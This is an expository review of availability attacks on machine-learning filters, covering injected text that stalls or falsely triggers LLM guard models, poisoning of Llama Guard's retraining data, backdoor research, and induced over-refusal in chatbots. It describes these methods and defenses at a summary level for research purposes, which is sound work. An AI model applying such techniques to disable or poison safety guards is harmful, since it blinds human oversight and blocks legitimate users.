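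Stalling can cause false positives even without a time limit. In tests on a programming agent that rates the risk of its own actions, text hidden in project files led it to rate ordinary steps as medium or high risk. It had given no high ratings before. The text stays in the project, so it would affect every later session in which an agent reads it, including other programmers' sessions.

Filtering the text beforehand did not work either. A common detector of malicious instructions gave it a probability below 0.1% of being malicious, since it reads like normal prose about safety. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a more capable guard makes the problem worse because it follows the text more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web shop, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down by a factor of 7, compared with 28 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

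A guard that gives short verdicts seems to be a better defense. ShieldAgent, one of the guards the researchers tested, normally writes about 170 tokens per check. They got 18 times as much output from it only by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who can only put text on a web page can't do. But the Llama Guard models also answer briefly, and they were the ones that a few dozen characters could cause to flag nearly every request as unsafe. Writing out an analysis may help a guard recognize such text as meaningless, if Zhang and colleagues are right about GPT-4o, but an attacker can then try to prolong the analysis.

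### Retraining a guard on poisoned attacks

Inserted text and altered pictures leave the guard itself unchanged, so requests without them go through as before. Poisoning the guard's training data also affects people who never encounter the attacker's material. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker controls a small share of the jailbreaks an operator uses to retrain a guard.

The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 jailbreaks and 3,000 ordinary requests. The attacker could influence only the examples that the operator labels as unsafe, and could not change any labels. A spammer who uses a dictionary attack against SpamBayes works under the same restriction. In both cases, the filter learns to treat innocent features as signs of something it should block.

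Without poisoning, the retrained guard wrongly flagged 0.8% to 3.2% of requests in four harmless collections. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it flagged 39% to 50%. The paper's introduction reports a stronger effect, with false alarms on up to 88% of ordinary requests at a poisoning rate of only 1%, or 60 examples. Either result would make the guard useless, but the two are hard to reconcile because five times as much poison should not do less harm.

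The effect is surprisingly large. If 300 of the examples labeled unsafe, 5% of the training set, looked exactly like ordinary requests, the training set would still contain ten times as many such requests labeled safe. By SpamBayes's formula, a word that appeared only in ordinary requests would score about 0.09 after this poisoning, which is still a clear sign of a legitimate message. A neural network evidently does not weigh the evidence this way. The training procedure may also have contributed, because it continued until the guard caught at least 90% of a held-out set of attacks that included poisoned ones.

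An attacker can also target one subject, much as a focused attack targets one message. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the guard rejected 98% of questions about professional law. Across five such attacks, each on a different subject, it rejected an average of 78% of questions on the chosen subject and 5% of those on other subjects. In another test, it flagged 98% of requests that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned its competitor Claude. Few of the 3,000 ordinary requests are likely to concern any one subject or product, so they do little to counteract the poisoning. Similarly, little of the other training data counteracted the 250 documents that taught language models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

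An attack can fail even when the attacker controls the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots directly on ten harmless requests, each followed by a refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 57% of harmless requests, but GPT-4o refused only 2%.

Huang and colleagues measured these false alarms on a single guard, using their own copy of the retraining process. They did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems, though before publishing they informed the developers they thought might be affected. None of these papers on guard models reports an attack on a public service. Even the agents in the study of stalled guards ran on systems the researchers had set up themselves.

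The researchers tested two defenses. In the first, a language model inspected each collected jailbreak before the operator used it. It missed 10% of the poisoned examples overall and 24% of the type that was hardest to detect, and it wrongly rejected 4% of the clean ones. An attacker might compensate by submitting about ten times as many examples, but that would be easier to notice. The second defense replaced the model that prepares the training examples with one that resists manipulation, which reduced false alarms on legal questions from 98% to zero. The researchers caution that they used a fixed attack and that one designed to get around the defense could do better.

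Operators could also test a retrained guard on ordinary requests before deploying it, much as RONI tests a spam filter on other mail. This requires one test per retraining instead of one per example, and would easily reveal a guard that rejects four requests in ten. Like RONI, it could miss a narrower attack. If 1% of ordinary requests concern law, a guard that rejects nearly all legal requests raises the overall false alarm rate by only about one percentage point, which an operator might attribute to chance. Testing each subject separately would catch this, but only if the operator had thought to include the subject the attacker chose.

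## Why robustness research turned to other attacks

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that almost invisible changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. A large literature followed on making classifiers robust to these altered inputs, which became known as adversarial examples, but availability attacks hardly appear in it. Poisoning researchers kept working on availability attacks, though much of their field's growth has been in other kinds of poisoning.

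### What the publication counts show

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, counted more than 150 papers from the previous two years on countermeasures to adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over 50 papers on such defenses used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random item, such as a photograph, may change it by a limited amount, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. The rules don't account for what happens to other people's items or whether the operator would keep using the classifier.

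Biggio and Roli also sorted attacks by the attacker's goal and by the data the attacker can change. Their table has no entry for availability attacks made through the inputs of a trained classifier, but it does include poisoning for availability. They named this as one of the most common attacks, along with evasion, in which the attacker disguises a harmful item to get it past a trained filter.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of poisoning attacks by goal. It classifies around 45 attacks from computer vision research, of which about 16 are indiscriminate, 10 are targeted and 19 are backdoor attacks. Most of the 16 date from after 2013, so research on indiscriminate poisoning continued. But only about four of them work on deep neural networks, whereas nearly all the backdoor attacks do. The survey also lists more than 70 defenses, at least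 17 of which address indiscriminate poisoning, including RONI.

Poisoning research grew. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of more than 80 papers, dates the first work to the mid-2000s and wide study to the late 2010s. Much of the later work concerned backdoors. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses, the first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017, and the number of defenses rose notably from 2021. Availability attacks therefore probably became a smaller share of the field, but this is an inference, since none of these surveys counts them by year.

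Research on poisoning language models follows the same pattern. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) sorted 65 papers under four overlapping headings: concepts, persistence, stealthiness and unique tasks. The two largest were stealthiness, with 39 papers on keeping poisoned inputs or outputs inconspicuous, and persistence, with 35 on whether poison survives defenses. No heading covers loss of service, although some of the papers may deal with it.

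Counting the papers that use the term "availability attack" would be misleading, because many later ones use it to mean faint changes to existing training data. The definition in *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), for example, excludes the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

Security researchers who turned to backdoors often knew the older work on poisoning well. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) reviews poisoning research from the attacks on worm-signature generators to availability attacks on support vector machines, regression models and neural networks, but its own attack is a backdoor that gets malware past a detector. Unfamiliarity with the earlier work may partly explain why researchers who study images neglected availability attacks, but it can't explain the choice of a backdoor here.

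### From hostile mail to photographs

Researchers may have turned to other attacks because they began to study a different kind of system. Biggio and Roli describe how two groups independently found similar ways to fool classifiers. Biggio's group wanted to evade spam and malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what neural networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected to see changes in the background or in the shape of an object, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

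Researchers usually train a laboratory image classifier once on a fixed dataset, so an outsider can't change what it learns by sending it new data. It also has no spammers trying to defeat it and no operator who might switch it off.

Under the standard rules, the attacker also has little reason to cause false positives, because he can change only the item he submits. A spammer gains nothing if the filter blocks his own message. To block other people's items, he has to change their inputs or the filter's training data. The attacks on guard models therefore had to rely on prompt templates and photographs that other people would use.

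This explanation is also an inference, because no source connects Szegedy and colleagues' discovery with the neglect of availability attacks. Biggio and Roli complain more generally that many of the newcomers overlooked a decade of security research and dated the field to 2014. Gilmer and colleagues agree that the two literatures developed mostly without close contact.

However, security researchers were studying evasion long before 2013. The first papers on evading learned spam filters appeared in 2004 and 2005, and spammers kept finding new disguises. In 2005 they began putting their text inside pictures, where filters that analyzed only text could not detect it. Filter developers responded by recognizing known pictures and extracting the text from new ones, so spammers added visual noise. Developers therefore had good reason to study evasion regardless of any interest in photographs. The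 2013 discovery explains the size of the later literature better than the choice of evasion over availability.

The difference between filters and image classifiers is also smaller than it seems. Biggio and Roli point out that many products reuse networks trained on large shared collections such as ImageNet, so poisoning one collection could damage all those products. For filters, they recommend frequent retraining on newly collected attacks, which still lets attackers insert training data, as the Berkeley attacks did.

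### Errors are easier to count than unusability

Robustness to adversarial examples has a simple score. For an item x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss L within a size limit ε:

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(x + δ, y)

The score is the share of items for which the classifier's output on x + δ* differs from y. Anyone with the same data and ε can compare two defenses.

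Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy helped establish this measure in a paper that followed the discovery of adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, report that the three intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues also take the number of papers that used the measure as evidence that measurable rules encourage follow-up work. They thus give ease of measurement as a reason for the popularity of small changes to images, and it is reasonable to infer that the same convenience drew attention away from availability attacks.

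The error rate counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two spam filters each make 90 mistakes on 1,000 messages. One lets 90 spam messages into the inbox, and the other hides 90 legitimate messages. Both have an error rate of 9%, but the second does far more harm.

The Berkeley classification avoided this problem by weighting errors by how much harm they do. Gilmer and colleagues extended the part covering attacks on trained systems, but for simplicity they counted each attack as either a success or a failure. They recognized that some errors do more harm than others, noting that spam filter designers already treat losing an important email as worse than delivering a spam message.

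False positives are easy to count, as the SpamBayes experiments showed, but nobody has measured how many an operator will accept before turning a filter off. That would require studying people as well as software, and the answer would probably differ between a private user and a hospital.

The simple score was also hard to compute correctly, so it was convenient mainly because everyone could agree on what it meant. Finding the worst change is NP-hard in general, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers instead use approximate searches, which can miss changes that would fool the classifier. By 2018, stronger searches had shown that 18 published defenses were less robust than their designers had reported.

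A score can also partly reflect the operator's situation. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison by Kannan and colleagues that weighs accuracy on ordinary items against accuracy under attack. One hardened model was worth using only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time, because it made more mistakes on ordinary items than the undefended model did. Researchers could make a similar comparison for false positives.

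### Damage that the operator would notice

Several researchers prefer targeted attacks and backdoors because these are harder to notice than availability attacks. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) focuses on them because they generally require less altered data and are harder to detect from a model's performance on held-out examples. Xu and colleagues also note that targeted poisoning has little effect on overall performance. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a model. The customer would notice poor accuracy during testing and reject the model, but a model with a backdoor could pass.

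This explanation is the best documented because it appears in the papers themselves. It fits a model trained once and tested thoroughly before use better than it fits a filter, which the operator has to retrain regularly on whatever arrives.

Suppose an operator retrains a spam filter on Monday, finds that it blocks a third of the legitimate test mail, and restores last week's version. If more poison arrives during the week, the next retrained version will be no better. Until the operator finds the poisoned messages, he has to keep using the old filter while spam changes. The attacker has then stopped the filter from learning without causing any false positives that users would notice. None of the availability experiments on spam filters tested this, and the harm would depend on how fast spam changes.

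Hidden attacks are also less reliable than their average success rates suggest. In Xu and colleagues' tests, targeted poisoning succeeded about 94% of the time on pictures that clean networks classified inconsistently during training. On pictures that those networks classified consistently, the success rate fell to 47% for some of the classes the attacker wanted the model to choose. Hidden attacks may therefore be harder to use when the attacker needs to change one particular decision.

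The argument from secrecy also involves confusing two of the Berkeley group's distinctions, targeted versus indiscriminate attacks and integrity versus availability attacks. A targeted attack is harder to notice than an indiscriminate one, whether it causes false negatives or false positives. A general test would probably miss the focused attack on SpamBayes, for example. Cinà and colleagues, however, pair indiscriminate poisoning with availability and targeted poisoning with integrity, so a targeted availability attack has no obvious place in their scheme. Researchers who learn the subject from a scheme like this may not think to study such attacks.

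### Poison that was too expensive to compute

Cinà and colleagues also give a technical reason why indiscriminate poisoning lagged behind on neural networks. The usual way to predict how training will respond to the poison requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. Storage grows with the square of the number of parameters, and computing time with the cube. For a small network with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries, and a network ten times as large takes a thousand times as long.

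In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker can use the same pattern on a large network as on a small one. This made backdoors an attractive research subject as networks grew.

More efficient methods of computing indiscriminate poison have existed since 2017, but Cinà and colleagues were still unsure in 2022 whether such poison could seriously damage deep networks in practice. Two of the attacks they reviewed worked on deep networks only because the attacker could alter most of the training data. Even the stronger attack by Lu and colleagues left a network usable. Researchers who wanted a striking result therefore had good reason to study other attacks.

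An attacker can avoid both difficulties by making the model slow instead of inaccurate. Cinà and colleagues describe sponge poisoning, a training attack that makes a model take longer to answer. An accuracy test would not reveal it. Later attacks that stall guard models have the same aim, but they work through the guard's inputs instead of its training.

### Early defenses and large mail providers

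The first defenses may have made the problem look less urgent. RONI rejected every dictionary message in the Berkeley tests, and ANTIDOTE halved the number of floods the traffic detector missed. The reasoning behind them also sounds conclusive. Biggio and Roli argued that a poisoned example must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so defenders can treat poison as outliers and remove it or limit its influence.

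No source says that researchers lost interest for this reason, and the evidence for the idea is weak. The early defenses had known gaps from the start, and by 2018 researchers had published poisoning attacks that passed several common checks. The 17 or more defenses in Cinà and colleagues' survey also suggest that many people considered the problem unsolved.

In research on adversarial examples, each new defense gave other researchers something to break, and each failure created a need for a better defense. The 18 defenses mentioned earlier went through this cycle within a few years. RONI and the dictionary attack never attracted as much competition, perhaps because running RONI on a neural network takes so much computing.

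The move to large mail providers may also have reduced interest in these attacks. If a large provider trained one filter on 100 million messages, an attacker would have to supply about a million messages to poison 1% of the training data. A provider can also judge mail by evidence that adding dictionary words to a message doesn't change, such as the sender's past behavior.

The claim that pooling mail discouraged research is also an inference, and it applies mainly to indiscriminate attacks. A rare word, such as the name of a small company, may occur in only a few dozen messages even in a very large collection. An attacker who wants the filter to treat that name as a sign of spam has to outweigh only those messages. A free mail provider also has to expect some users to mislabel mail on purpose.

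### Real attackers and practical concerns

Gilmer and colleagues' main criticism was that defenses against tiny changes rarely correspond to anything a real attacker would do. They described eight situations they found more realistic, such as streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter, unlocking a stolen phone, and getting malware past a detector. None of the eight attackers wants to make the system unusable. So even a paper about realistic goals left out availability attacks, partly because it covered attacks on trained systems and not poisoning.

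"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" exempts earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from its criticism because that work started from real threats. Its test for other research is whether a motivated attacker would choose the method over simpler ones. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker. Availability attacks don't easily pass this test if the attacker can't influence training, as Barreno and colleagues had already suspected.

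Biggio and Roli nevertheless mention an alleged case that resembles an availability attack. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of poisoning competing products by submitting false positive examples to VirusTotal, a service that antivirus companies use to share samples. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing. If the accusation were true, the motive would resemble that of the rival bidder in the SpamBayes paper, since a virus scanner that removes harmless files loses its customers' trust. An accusation that the company denies is weak evidence that such attacks happen, but the motive is plausible.

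Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because hostile users had taught it, through conversations on Twitter, to post racist and offensive remarks. Tay was not a filter, and these users may not have wanted Microsoft to withdraw it. But Microsoft still gave up on a system that had learned from hostile users, which is the outcome Barreno and colleagues had imagined for an intrusion detector in 2006.

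Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which poisoning was the largest concern of firms that use machine learning. These firms may have been thinking of a backdoor, an offensive chatbot or a filter that blocks their customers, so the survey does not show that they fear availability attacks in particular.

The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists availability breakdown among attackers' main objectives, alongside integrity violations and privacy compromises. A taxonomy describes what attackers might try, but it doesn't measure how often they try it or how much research each attack receives.

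Some recent work on intrusion detection considers availability but does not study attacks on it. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a detector in which a language model compares new traffic with labeled records of past traffic. They cite the old warning that a false positive rate of even 1% can produce thousands of false alarms a day, and require that their defense not raise that rate much. But in the poisoning attacks they model, records of attacks are relabeled as benign, which helps intruders get through.

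An attacker who can write to the training records could also relabel ordinary traffic as hostile. In the main dataset, 97.5% of the traffic is benign, so false alarms would soon outnumber true ones. The defense checks whether a record's label matches the kind of traffic it most resembles. It might catch these false labels too, but it was designed to catch labels that hide attacks.
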